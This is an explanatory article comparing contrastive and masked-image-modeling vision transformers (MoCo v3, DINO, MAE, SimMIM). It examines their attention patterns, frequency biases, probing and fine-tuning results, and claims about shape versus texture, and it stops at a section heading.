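# Shape, texture and frequency biases of contrastive and masked-image-modeling vision transformers

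## What does each kind of pretraining ask a network to do?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Training usually has two stages. During pretraining, the network learns general visual features from a large collection of images, and afterwards an engineer adapts it to a particular task, such as naming the main object in a photograph. Pretraining doesn't need human labels if the images themselves provide something to predict. Two kinds of this self-supervised pretraining dominate for ViTs. View-matching methods, which include contrastive learning and self-distillation, make two altered copies of an image and train the network to give both similar outputs. Masked image modeling (MIM) hides part of the image and trains the network to fill it in.

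Contrastive learning and masked image modeling (MIM) produce noticeably different networks. Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) concluded in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* that contrastive learning favors global, low-frequency information, which they equate with shape, and that MIM favors local, high-frequency information, which they equate with texture. Whether they are right, and whether such a bias predicts how a network performs on noisy or blurred images, depends a good deal on the details of the training tasks and the measurements.

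### Patches, tokens and self-attention

The standard ViT design comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). A ViT with 16-pixel patches cuts a 224 × 224 color image into a 14 × 14 grid, giving $N = HW/P^2 = 224 \cdot 224 / 16^2 = 196$ patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 color values, which a single learned matrix turns into a vector called a token. The network adds a position embedding to each token, a vector that encodes the patch's place in the grid, and puts a "class token" at the front of the sequence. The class token corresponds to no patch. It gathers information from the other tokens, and its final value can represent the whole image.

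Tokens exchange information through self-attention. From every token the layer computes three vectors, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and then

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q k^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = A v,$$

where $D_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Row $i$ of the matrix $A$ is a set of positive weights that add up to one: they give the share that token $i$ takes from each token in the sequence. Plot that row over the 14 × 14 grid and you have an attention map for query token $i$. ViT-B, the mid-sized model in most of the experiments that matter here, has 12 layers and runs 12 such operations ("heads") side by side in each. After each attention step a small network processes every token separately.

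The self-attention formula doesn't favor neighboring patches. A patch in the top left corner can draw on one in the bottom right corner in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network has locality built into every layer. Whether a ViT attends locally or globally therefore depends largely on its training, so attention maps are a sensible place to look for the effects of a pretraining objective.

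### Matching two views: MoCo v3 and DINO

MoCo v3 is the contrastive method in Park and colleagues' main comparison. Chen, Xie and He (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, describe one training step as follows. The program takes two random crops of a photograph and distorts each, for instance in color and sharpness. One encoder turns the first crop into a vector $q$. A second encoder turns the other crop into $k^+$, the "positive". The other photographs in the batch supply the "negatives" $k^-$. The loss, known as InfoNCE, is

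$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_0/\tau}}{e^{s_0/\tau} + e^{s_1/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_n/\tau}}.$$

Here $s_0 = q \cdot k^+$ is the similarity between $q$ and its positive, and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the dot products of $q$ with the $n$ negatives. All the vectors have length one, so a dot product is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature $\tau$, 0.2 by default, sets how strongly differences in similarity count.

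The formula is the loss of an ordinary classifier whose correct answer is the other crop of the same photograph. With the usual batch of 4,096 images, there are 4,095 wrong answers. A network that gives every pair the same similarity has a loss of log 4,096, or about 8.3. If $q$ matches its positive perfectly and is orthogonal to every negative, the loss drops to about 3.4. The program then swaps the roles of the two crops and adds the second loss to the first.

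Only the first encoder learns from the gradient. The second is a moving average of the first: after each step its weights become 99% of their old values plus 1% of the first encoder's. (The first encoder also carries a small extra prediction module, which the average leaves out.)

DINO drops the negatives. In this method, from Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, a student network $g_{\theta_s}$ and a teacher network $g_{\theta_t}$ of identical design each output $K$ numbers per view. A softmax turns the numbers into a probability distribution. For the student,

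$$P_s(x)^{(i)} = \frac{\exp\!\big(g_{\theta_s}(x)^{(i)}/\tau_s\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\!\big(g_{\theta_s}(x)^{(k)}/\tau_s\big)},$$

and likewise $P_t$ for the teacher, with its own temperature $\tau_t$. The $K$ entries have no meaning fixed in advance. They work like categories that the two networks settle on as training proceeds. The student's weights then change so as to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} = \sum_{j=1}^{2} \; \sum_{v \in V \setminus \{u_j\}} H\big(P_t(u_j), P_s(v)\big), \qquad H(a,b) = -\sum_i a^{(i)} \log b^{(i)}.$$

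Here $V$ is the set of all views of one image. It contains two large crops, $u_1$ and $u_2$, at 224 pixels, and several small crops at 96 pixels that each cover less than half of the image. The inner sum runs over every view $v$ except the large crop $u_j$. The cross-entropy $H$ is small when the student assigns high probability to the same outputs as the teacher. The student receives all the views, but the teacher receives only the large crops. So the student may be given a crop showing a cat's ear and some sofa, and have to produce the distribution that the teacher produced from a crop showing most of the cat.

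The two networks could agree perfectly without learning anything by giving the same output for every image. MoCo's negatives prevent this. Caron and colleagues instead apply two corrections to the teacher's output. Subtracting a running average keeps any single one of the $K$ entries from dominating, but pushes the output toward a flat distribution. A low temperature (0.04 rising to 0.07, against 0.1 for the student) pushes the other way. The teacher's weights are again a slow average of the student's.

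The labels for these methods are a bit loose. MoCo v3 has a contrastive loss, but it also has an averaged second encoder and a prediction module, both familiar from self-distillation, so *A Study on Self-Supervised Pretraining for Vision Problems in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2024) counts it in both families. More important here, MoCo v3 and DINO both train the network to keep whatever survives the cropping and distortion and discard the rest. Scardecchia (2025), in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, calls the discarded part "style", a reasonable term, though the engineer's choice of distortions determines what counts as style.

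### Filling in hidden patches: MAE and SimMIM

In a masked autoencoder, or MAE, the network gets one view and most of it is missing. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hide a random 75% of the patches, which for a 224-pixel image means 147 hidden and 49 visible. The encoder, a normal ViT, processes only the 49. Next comes a decoder, a smaller transformer with 8 blocks. Its input is the 49 encoded tokens plus 147 copies of a single learned "mask token", each with the position embedding of the patch it replaces. The decoder's output is a guess at the pixel values of every patch, and the loss is the mean squared error over the hidden ones:

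$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} \frac{1}{768}\, \lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert_2^2,$$

with $M$ the set of hidden patches, $x_i$ the 768 true color values of patch $i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ the predicted ones. After pretraining He and colleagues throw the decoder away and keep the encoder.

Nearby pixels resemble one another, so if only a few patches were hidden, the network could fill them in by extending lines and colors from the surrounding patches, without representing anything about cats. Hiding three quarters of the patches makes that much harder.

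SimMIM, the masked method in Park and colleagues' main comparison, has no deep decoder. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *SimMIM*, feed the mask tokens into the encoder together with the visible patches, and a single linear layer converts each output token into pixels. By default they hide 60% of the image in blocks of 32 × 32 pixels and use the absolute error in place of the squared one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimMIM}} = \frac{1}{\Omega(x_M)}\, \lVert y_M - x_M \rVert_1,$$

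where $x_M$ and $y_M$ are the true and predicted values of the hidden pixels and $\Omega(x_M)$ is how many values there are. A linear layer is enough because the mask tokens can already collect information from the visible patches inside the encoder, according to the survey *Masked Modeling for Self-supervised Representation Learning on Vision and Beyond* (2024). A third masked method, BEiT, predicts a discrete code for each hidden patch, and the codes come from a separate network that someone must train first.

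A network trained to reconstruct masked pixels has to turn abstract features back into pixels somewhere. MAE can leave that work to its decoder, but SimMIM lacks one, so the work falls to the last layers of the encoder, which researchers later inspect. He and colleagues' ablations on ViT-L, a larger model, suggest how much this matters. Deepening the decoder from 1 block to 8 raised the accuracy of a simple classifier on the frozen features from 65.5% to 73.5%. Putting mask tokens into the encoder, as SimMIM does, cut that accuracy from 73.5% to 59.6%. When SimMIM's late layers look odd next to MoCo v3's, part of the reason may be that they also have to produce pixels.

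### One target per image, or one per patch

Park and colleagues call contrastive learning "image-level" supervision and MIM "token-level". In MoCo v3 and DINO, the loss depends on one vector per view, computed from the class token. The patch tokens affect the loss only through the class token, and no term depends directly on whether they differ from one another. MAE and SimMIM have a separate target for each hidden patch, so hidden patches with different contents need different predictions.

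MAE depends more on position embeddings than MoCo v3 does. In MAE the mask tokens are all copies of one vector, so without position embeddings the decoder could not determine which part of the image each one represents. When Chen and colleagues removed the position embeddings from MoCo v3, the accuracy of a linear classifier on its features fell only from 76.5% to 74.9%. Without them, the network receives an unordered set of 16-pixel patches, which gives it little information about the outline of anything much larger than a patch. The contrastive task can therefore be solved fairly well with little access to global shape, which is a reason for caution in inferring a shape bias from the objective alone. The normal MoCo v3 may still use shape, since a network may use a cue it could have managed without.

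### Linear probing and fine-tuning

The accuracies so far in this comparison come from linear probing. The researcher freezes the pretrained network, discards the modules used only for pretraining, and trains a single linear layer to predict class labels from the features. The labels are usually those of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The models discussed here were pretrained on the same images without the labels. Fine-tuning also adds a new output layer to the pretrained network, but it then trains all the weights on the labels.

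The choice of protocol changes the ranking. Xie and colleagues collected these ImageNet accuracies for ViT-B:

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning (%) | Linear probing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 82.8 | 78.2 |
| MoCo v3 | 83.2 | 76.7 |
| BEiT | 83.2 | 56.7 |
| SimMIM | 83.8 | 56.7 |

After fine-tuning, all four methods score within one point of each other, with SimMIM the highest. Under linear probing, the masked methods score about twenty points lower than the others. Xie and colleagues probed SimMIM's best-performing intermediate layer, so the specialized last layers can't fully explain the gap.

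He and colleagues tested whether the masked network lacks the information or holds it in a form that a linear layer can't read. They used partial fine-tuning, training only the last few blocks of MAE's ViT-L encoder and freezing the rest. Training just one block raised accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%. MoCo v3 was ahead when no blocks were trained, but MAE overtook it when one block of each was trained. Much of the information was evidently already in MAE's frozen features, but not in a form that a linear layer could read.

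Both probing and fine-tuning complicate claims about the biases that pretraining produces. A probe picks up information that pretraining made easy to extract, and can miss information that is present but entangled. Fine-tuning with a million labels changes the features, so a bias measured afterwards comes partly from the supervised training. A shape or robustness score is hard to interpret without knowing which protocol produced it.

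### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness changes across an image. A Fourier transform rewrites the image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the whole frame to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. A low-pass filter keeps the broad waves, and a high-pass filter keeps the fine ones.

The low-pass version of a photograph of a ginger cat on a gray sofa looks like the scene through a steamed-up window. It shows an orange mass on a gray background, brighter on the side toward the lamp, with two soft bumps where the ears should be. The whiskers and the weave of the cloth are gone. The high-pass version is flat gray, with thin lines showing single hairs, whiskers, threads and, quite clearly, the outline of the cat.

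"Shape is low frequency" is best treated as an approximation, as that outline shows. A sharp edge is an abrupt jump in brightness, and building one out of waves takes fine waves as well as broad ones. The literature isn't consistent about which frequencies carry shape. According to *Frequency-Guided Masking for Enhanced Vision Self-Supervised Learning* (2024), high-level semantics and low-level details separate into different frequency components, and Park and colleagues assign shape to the low frequencies and texture to the high ones. But *Masked Frequency Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* (2022) assigns colors and styles to the low frequencies and the object's "outline or silhouette structure" largely to the high ones. Both descriptions fit the cat, because people use "shape" for both its coarse layout, which is low-frequency, and its crisp contour, which also needs high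 frequencies.

A second ambiguity is whether frequency is measured in the pixels or in the features as they change from token to token over the 14 × 14 grid. The fastest change the grid can represent is an alternation between neighboring tokens, which is one cycle per 32 pixels, and fur is much finer than that. In a picture of a cat on a sofa, a feature that means "fur here" responds to a fine texture, but it stays high across the whole cat and low across the sofa, so it varies slowly over the grid. A network could therefore depend on texture and still have low-frequency features. Park and colleagues measured frequency both ways, in the features and with noise added to the pixels, and the two results should be interpreted separately.

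Kaiming He and colleagues replaced MAE's pixel targets with the 96 largest principal components of each patch, which discards much of the fine detail. Fine-tuning accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.6% and linear probing accuracy from 73.5% to 72.3%. They take this as a sign that high frequencies are useful to the method, which is probably right, though the drop is modest.

### Corrupted images and how to score them

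The usual test of how a classifier copes with degraded pictures is ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the ImageNet validation images and applied 15 algorithmic corruptions:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
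- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes in five severities. Applying them to the 50,000 validation images produces 3.75 million test images, according to *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test how a network handles corruptions it has not seen before.

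Some corruptions are much harder than others, so they scale every error by that of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Write $E_{s,c}$ for a classifier's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Then

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15} \sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c .$$

Papers report the mean corruption error (mCE) multiplied by 100. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, scored 76.7 in the original paper. This means that its errors, averaged over the corruptions, were about three quarters of AlexNet's, not that it misclassified 76.7% of the corrupted images.

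Other papers report the plain average error, $\frac{1}{75}\sum_{c}\sum_{s} E_{s,c}$, which is a percentage of images. The two measures can disagree. In an invented benchmark with only two corruptions, AlexNet fails on 90% of the noisy images and 60% of the brightened ones. Network A fails on 45% and 30%, and network B on 54% and 21%. Both have a plain average error of 37.5%, but A's mCE is 50 and B's is 47.5, because the scaling gives more weight to each percentage point on the corruption where AlexNet fails less often. If one family of networks handles noise better and the other handles brightness or contrast better, as one might roughly expect from a frequency bias, the choice of measure can determine which family ranks higher.

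Both numbers also depend on clean accuracy, since a network that makes fewer mistakes on intact photographs starts with an advantage on damaged ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error from its corrupted errors before dividing the classifier's figures by AlexNet's. By that measure ResNets were no more robust than AlexNet, and perhaps a little worse, even though their ordinary mCE was far lower. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have generated the corrupted images with slightly different pipelines and divided by different AlexNet figures. A gap of a point or so between two papers may therefore have nothing to do with the networks.

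## How do the attention maps and features differ?

Park and colleagues ran ImageNet validation images through the published ViT-B/16 networks of MoCo v3 and SimMIM. They compared which patches each token attends to and how the tokens change from layer to layer. Most of these measurements need no labels or further training.

### Attention distance

Attention distance is how far away, on average, a token gathers its information. For each query token $q$, take the distance on the patch grid to every token $k$ and weight it by the attention that $q$ gives to $k$:

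$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\sum_{k} A_{qk}\,\lVert p_q - p_k \rVert,$$

where $p_q$ and $p_k$ are the two positions on the grid and $N$ is the number of patches. MoCo's attention distance is well above SimMIM's, most clearly in the later layers. Park and colleagues conclude that MoCo's late layers capture global patterns such as the shape of an object.

MoCo's long attention distance supports the claim that its attention is global, but isn't enough to show that it captures shape. A head that spread its attention evenly over all 196 patches would also have a long attention distance, and it would carry no information about any outline. For shape, Park and colleagues rely at this stage on pictures of attention maps, in which MoCo's late layers pick out the object and its boundary.

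### Attention homogeneity

Park and colleagues compared the attention maps of two query tokens from different parts of the same image. In SimMIM the maps differ, and each gives more weight to patches that are near its query or resemble it. In MoCo's later layers the two maps are almost identical, which Park and colleagues call a collapse into homogeneity. In the photograph of the cat on the sofa, a token on the cat's ear and a token on the upholstery would attend to nearly the same patches, most of them on the cat.

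To measure it they use normalized mutual information (NMI). Pick a query token at random, each with probability $1/N$, and then pick a key token using that query's row of the attention matrix as the probabilities. This defines a joint distribution $p(q,k) = A_{qk}/N$, in which $p(k)$ is the average of all the rows. Then

$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}, \qquad I(q,k) = \sum_{q,k} p(q,k)\log\frac{p(q,k)}{p(q)\,p(k)},$$

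where $H$ is entropy. The mutual information $I$ is the amount by which knowing the query narrows down the key.

Suppose an image has four tokens. If each attends only to itself, $I$ and both entropies equal $\log 4$, and NMI is 1. If tokens 1 and 2 each split their attention evenly between the two of them, and tokens 3 and 4 do the same, $I$ drops to $\log 2$ and NMI to 0.5. If all four have the same attention map, the key is independent of the query, and NMI is 0.

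MoCo's NMI is clearly lower than SimMIM's in the later layers, and the same difference appears in two smaller ViTs. Around MoCo's third layer, however, its average NMI is close to or above SimMIM's because a few heads there have an NMI near 1. Most of MoCo's heads therefore have homogeneous attention maps, especially in the late layers, but a few early heads do not.

Some researchers use this quantity to measure locality. *UNIP* (2025), a paper on segmenting infrared images, equates high NMI with local attention and low NMI with global attention, and *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) uses the mutual information itself to quantify "locality bias". But NMI measures how much attention depends on the query, which isn't quite the same as locality. *Growing to See* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) points out that NMI is zero whenever all queries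 share one attention map, whether that map is broad or narrow. If every token attended to the same two patches in a corner, for example, NMI would be 0 even though the attention isn't global. NMI can also be high without local attention, and would be 1 if each token attended only to the patch on the opposite side of the image. Judging locality therefore also requires measuring attention distance.

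### What shared attention does to the tokens

A ViT adds the output of each attention step to the token that went in, so token $x_i$ becomes $x_i + \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ (leaving out a learned matrix that makes no difference here). When all the rows of $A$ are equal, the sum is the same vector $c$ for every token, and

$$(x_i + c) - (x_j + c) = x_i - x_j .$$

The attention step then moves the whole cloud of 196 tokens without changing the distances inside it.

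Park and colleagues found roughly this when they plotted the tokens of sample images before and after attention. In MoCo, an image's tokens shift together. The size and direction of the shift depend on the image, so the tokens of different images move apart, which makes the images easier to classify. SimMIM's tokens each move differently. The plots aren't strictly comparable, since they show MoCo's last layer and SimMIM's first, which Park and colleagues consider the crucial layer of each. But a second plot, of 3,528 last-layer tokens from 18 images, fits the same pattern, with MoCo's tokens forming a compact cluster for every image and SimMIM's tokens from different images intermingling.

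Park and colleagues measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, between the outputs of different heads, between tokens before and after an attention step, and between tokens from different places in the image. In the later layers, MoCo scores higher than SimMIM on all three. Adding heads (from ViT-S to ViT-B) made SimMIM's representations more diverse but hardly affected MoCo's. Adding layers (from ViT-B to ViT-L) gave MoCo attention steps that changed the tokens very little. They infer that contrastive pretraining leaves much of a large network's capacity unused, which would explain why masked methods do better after fine-tuning at large sizes.

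That inference needs some care because ViT-L was pretrained with a quarter of the other models' batch size, owing to limited memory. MoCo v3 takes its negatives from the rest of the batch, so ViT-L also had an easier contrastive task.

Cosine similarity between tokens can be high even when a linear classifier can separate them. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a similarity of 0.96. The difference between the vectors is unchanged, so a linear classifier can still separate them. High similarity is therefore almost automatic when attention adds nearly the same vector to every token. Park and colleagues conclude that contrastive learning loses the ability to distinguish tokens, but this measurement can't establish that.

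Park and colleagues stacked the 196 tokens of an image into a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how far the tokens spread along each of their main directions. They report these values on a log scale, relative to the largest value at the same depth. In MoCo, the 64th and 128th values stay level or fall as depth increases, whereas in SimMIM they rise until the last few layers. The order reversed when they used one averaged vector per image to measure the spread of images rather than tokens. That spread grows with depth in MoCo but hardly grows in SimMIM.

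These values are relative, and the contrast is weaker in the absolute values given in an appendix. The second-largest absolute singular value grows in most layers of both networks. The exception is MoCo's first layer, which pulls tokens and images together into a small region and which Park and colleagues compare to an embedding step. In later layers, MoCo's token clouds grow along a leading direction but don't grow in proportion along the many smaller ones.

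### The Fourier measurement

Park and colleagues also measured spatial frequency in the features. A layer outputs a list of feature values for each token, so the values of one feature across the 14 × 14 token grid form a small image. They took the Fourier transform of these images and subtracted the log amplitude at the lowest frequency from the log amplitude at the highest. The difference is much lower for MoCo than for SimMIM. They interpret this to mean that MoCo mainly uses global structure and shape, while SimMIM mainly uses narrow structures and fine texture.

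For example, with four tokens in a row, the lowest-frequency amplitude is the sum of the values, and the highest-frequency amplitude is the first value minus the second plus the third minus the fourth.

| Feature values of the four tokens | Lowest frequency | Highest frequency | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 3, 1 | 8 | 4 | −0.7 |
| 2.1, 1.9, 2.1, 1.9 | 8 | 0.4 | −3.0 |
| 13, 11, 13, 11 | 48 | 4 | −2.5 |

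The second row has the same pattern as the first, but its tokens are more alike, and this alone makes the result far more "low-frequency". In the third row, the tokens differ exactly as much as in the first, but adding 10 to each token still lowers the log ratio. MoCo's attention adds nearly the same vector to all tokens, which lowers the ratio in the same way wherever that vector has the same sign as the tokens' average.

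The calculation doesn't refer to pixels, so it measures how much the features vary between tokens and can't show which image frequencies the network uses. For example, a feature that responds to the average brightness of a patch doesn't depend on fine detail. Yet on a checkerboard whose squares are the size of a patch, it alternates from token to token, which is the highest frequency the grid allows. The "fur here" feature does the reverse, since it depends on fine detail but varies slowly over the grid.

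The NMI, token-similarity and Fourier results are not independent evidence. If all queries share an attention map, attention adds the same vector to every token, which raises the tokens' cosine similarity and lowers their high-frequency share. Park and colleagues also ran separate tests on the input side, using frequency-limited noise and Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs with altered textures. The claim about shape and texture depends far more on these tests.

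### SimMIM's last layers as a decoder

Park and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the frozen features of each layer to find out where the class information is. SimMIM has higher accuracy in the early layers and MoCo in the later ones. MoCo's accuracy keeps rising with depth, while SimMIM's peaks partway through and then falls. SimMIM's best layer is less accurate than MoCo's best.

As SimMIM drops at the end, the smaller singular values of its tokens also decline, and the features in its last four layers lose high frequencies. Attention in those layers is still local, so this loss can't have the same cause as MoCo's low-frequency features. Park and colleagues attribute it to SimMIM's lack of a deep decoder, which leaves the decoding to the last encoder layers. Features made for predicting pixels don't have to separate cats from dogs. They may also be smooth, because the exact hairs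 in a hidden patch are mostly unpredictable and a blurry prediction risks less error than a detailed one.

MAE is a good test of this account because its decoder is a separate network. Park and colleagues ran MAE's encoder and decoder on unmasked images. The later encoder layers, except the last, keep their high frequencies, while the decoder emphasizes low frequencies and outputs blurred images. NMI follows a similar pattern. It is lower in MAE's later encoder layers than in SimMIM's, and higher in MAE's decoder. Strongly query-dependent attention seems to go with filling in patches from their neighbors, and in MAE much of that can happen in the decoder, which is discarded after pretraining.

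Part of the late-layer difference between MoCo and SimMIM therefore arises because MoCo's late layers act as an encoder while SimMIM's act as a decoder. SimMIM's middle layers, or MAE, are probably better places to study how masked prediction affects a network's representation.

### Other methods, and the effect of fine-tuning

Park and colleagues write that DINO, BEiT and MAE have consistent properties. They report only attention distance and NMI for DINO and BEiT, and add the Fourier analysis just described for MAE. They also report the two attention measures for a version of MoCo v3 without the slow-moving average, which they treat as a form of the older contrastive method SimCLR. On these two measures, the view-matching methods group together, with longer distances and lower NMI than the masked ones. The similarity, singular-value and layer-by-layer results come from MoCo v3 and SimMIM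 alone.

Fine-tuning on ImageNet labels narrows the gaps between MoCo and SimMIM. SimMIM's late layers change most. Their NMI falls considerably, and they begin to favor low frequencies, as MoCo's already do. MoCo still generally has lower NMI and lower-frequency features.

Park and colleagues also reset some blocks of the pretrained networks to random values before fine-tuning. Resetting the early blocks hurt SimMIM more than MoCo, and resetting the late blocks hurt SimMIM little. This fits the idea that SimMIM's useful features are in its early layers. They note that the experiment was a single run, with one fine-tuning recipe for both networks.

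### Independent comparisons

In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) compared six ViT-B/16 networks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs: DINO, MoCo v3, MAE, BEiT, a network trained on class labels, and CLIP, which learns from image captions. Their measurements of attention distance agree with Park and colleagues'. All six networks begin with many long-range heads, and the average distance shrinks around layers 3 to 6. In their last layers, DINO, MoCo v3, CLIP and the supervised network have only long-range heads, while MAE and BEiT keep a mixture, with a lower average distance. Training on labels or captions therefore leads to late global attention, as view matching does. Unlike the other four networks, MAE and BEiT have no loss on a summary of the whole image.

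All six networks also contain heads in which each token attends to a neighbor at a fixed offset, such as the patch directly above it. These heads are very local and have a high NMI, even though no token attends to itself.

At least some of a masked model's attention heads find the object in an image, although averaging over heads hides this. This is in tension with the claim that masked models struggle to recognize whole objects. Walmer and colleagues thresholded the class token's attention maps and measured how well they overlapped with hand-drawn object outlines. For the best head in each layer, MoCo v3, MAE and BEiT all came close to DINO, a method known for this ability. The overlap stopped improving around layers 3 to 6 in every network.

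Nearest-neighbor classification also suggests that BEiT's last layers act as a decoder. BEiT, which has no separate decoder, gets its best accuracy from layer 8 of 12, whereas MAE, which has one, gets its best from layer 12.

*Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes et al., 2023) compares DINO, MoCo v3 and MAE using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how well the pairwise similarities between images in one network's features match those in another's. DINO and MoCo v3 are very similar except in the last three blocks, and MAE is very dissimilar to both. The first quarter of MAE's layers corresponds to the first half of the other networks'. Attention and normalization layers account for most of the disagreement, and the fully connected layers differ much less. Two view-matching networks remain more similar to each other than to MAE even when one is a convolutional network, so the objective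 matters more than the architecture in this comparison.

Walmer and colleagues also used CKA. They found that, in the last layer, MAE's class token is as similar to DINO's and MoCo v3's as it is to BEiT's, and its patch tokens are closer to DINO's and MoCo v3's than to BEiT's. The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, and both find that DINO and MoCo v3 are the closest pair. But Walmer and colleagues compared only final outputs and included BEiT, whose last layers double as a decoder. Shekhar and colleagues compared all the layers, including attention steps, and their only other reconstruction-trained network was convolutional. CKA has no agreed value at which two networks count as similar, so whether MAE is judged similar to DINO and MoCo v3 depends on which other networks are in the comparison. Walmer and colleagues' result does imply that masked image modeling doesn't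 produce a single kind of representation.

Shekhar and colleagues also found that MAE spreads its class information across its layers, while MoCo v3 has nearly all of it in the last layer. A linear classifier on the final class token reached 76.3% accuracy for MoCo v3 and 67.7% for MAE. When the classifier used the class tokens from all layers, MAE rose to 70.1% and MoCo v3 fell to 75.8%. They also trained an image generator to reconstruct pictures from the features. With DINO or MoCo v3 features, the generated object could face either way, but with MAE features it kept its original direction. View matching had made the features ignore left and right, which helps in naming an animal but would hurt in a task where direction matters.

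After fine-tuning, MAE came to resemble the pretrained MoCo v3. The attention layers, which had differed the most before fine-tuning, became the most similar. This agrees with Park and colleagues' finding for SimMIM.

### Similar tokens and dense prediction

Park and colleagues argue that contrastive learning should do worse on tasks that need an answer for every region of the image, because it produces tokens that are nearly alike. They cite published object-detection results in which masked methods lead after fine-tuning. But in an appendix to the same paper, they report the opposite ranking on ADE20K, a benchmark on which a network must label every pixel. With their own pretraining, the contrastive method MoCo scores 39.7 and the masked method SimMIM 35.4 in mean overlap with the true regions (mIoU; higher is better).

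The frozen features in Walmer and colleagues' comparison don't favor masked methods either. Here are the best results of each network, with the best layer in parentheses:

| Network | Image classification, nearest neighbors (%) | Tracking object masks through video | Matching keypoints between images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 76.1 (12) | 0.60 (12) | 28.3 (9) |
| MoCo v3 | 71.6 (12) | 0.61 (11) | 25.9 (9) |
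| MAE | 45.2 (12) | 0.54 (12) | 22.7 (11) |
| BEiT | 26.8 (8) | 0.58 (9) | 24.1 (8) |

The masked networks are far behind on classification, which needs one answer per image. On the two local tasks, they nearly catch up. Although MoCo v3's tokens are similar to one another, they differ enough for the network to follow an object through a video slightly better than any masked network here. On keypoints, DINO and MoCo v3 peak at layer 9, before the layers where Park and colleagues found homogeneity strongest, so homogeneity may do some harm, but only near the end of the network.

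Shekhar and colleagues did find an advantage for MAE when they attached a detector to frozen networks. MAE reached an average precision of 30.3, against 28.8 for MoCo v3. The gain came from small objects (18.7 against 15.5), while MoCo v3 was marginally ahead on large ones (40.2 against 39.9). This is roughly what we would expect from MAE's more local attention and MoCo v3's more global attention. However, standard DINO beat MAE and fell behind only when trained without the small crops, so the choice of crops made as much difference as the choice between contrastive learning and masked image modeling.

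In their one direct intervention, Park and colleagues restricted MoCo's attention to a window around each token. Smaller windows lowered linear probing accuracy but raised accuracy after fine-tuning. Local attention evidently helps a contrastive network under fine-tuning, where masked methods also do well, though the experiment used ImageNet classification, not a dense task.

### DINOv2 and DINOv3

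Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained a 24-layer network on ImageNet with DINOv3, a successor to DINO, and computed attention distance, entropy and NMI for every layer. Attention is most local and most query-dependent around layer 11. It then broadens over most of the remaining layers while NMI generally declines, which is the late pattern that Park and colleagues described for MoCo. However, DINOv3 is a hybrid, because its loss includes a patch-level term, iBOT, that trains the student to match the teacher's output at hidden patches. The late broadening therefore suggests that a separate target for each patch doesn't by itself keep attention local.

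Because of its patch-level term, DINOv3 is also a poor test of how pure view matching affects dense prediction. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its ViT-L beats DINOv2, the strongest competitor, by more than 6 mIoU points on ADE20K. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) found that DINOv2's attention maps segment objects better than those of CLIP or a network trained on labels, but the comparison included no masked network.

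Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues mainly studied networks that grow during training. They start with four layers and insert copies of layers, four at a time, until the network reaches full depth. The loss, the images and the final architecture stay the same. In DINOv3, the local phase moves earlier, from around layer 11 to layers 3 to 6. In MAE, adding the copies at the end produces a repeating cycle. Each group of four layers begins with broad attention that depends little on the query, and its third layer is local and strongly query-dependent. The cycle persisted after ten times the usual amount of training. The grown MAE also had higher linear probing accuracy, 63.6% against 60.3%. An MAE can therefore have broad, nearly query-independent layers at regular intervals throughout its depth, with no change to what it predicts.

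## Why would the objectives produce these differences?

Park and colleagues hypothesize that their findings result from the different training targets. Contrastive learning has one target per image, so it should teach a network patterns that span the image. MIM has one target per hidden patch, so it should teach patterns in and around single patches. They don't derive the attention maps or the frequencies from the loss functions. Theorists have since tried to do that for networks and images simple enough to analyze mathematically. They can explain fairly well why all the tokens of a contrastive network attend to the same place, but they haven't explained why such a network would prefer shape to texture.

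### Attention in a one-layer network

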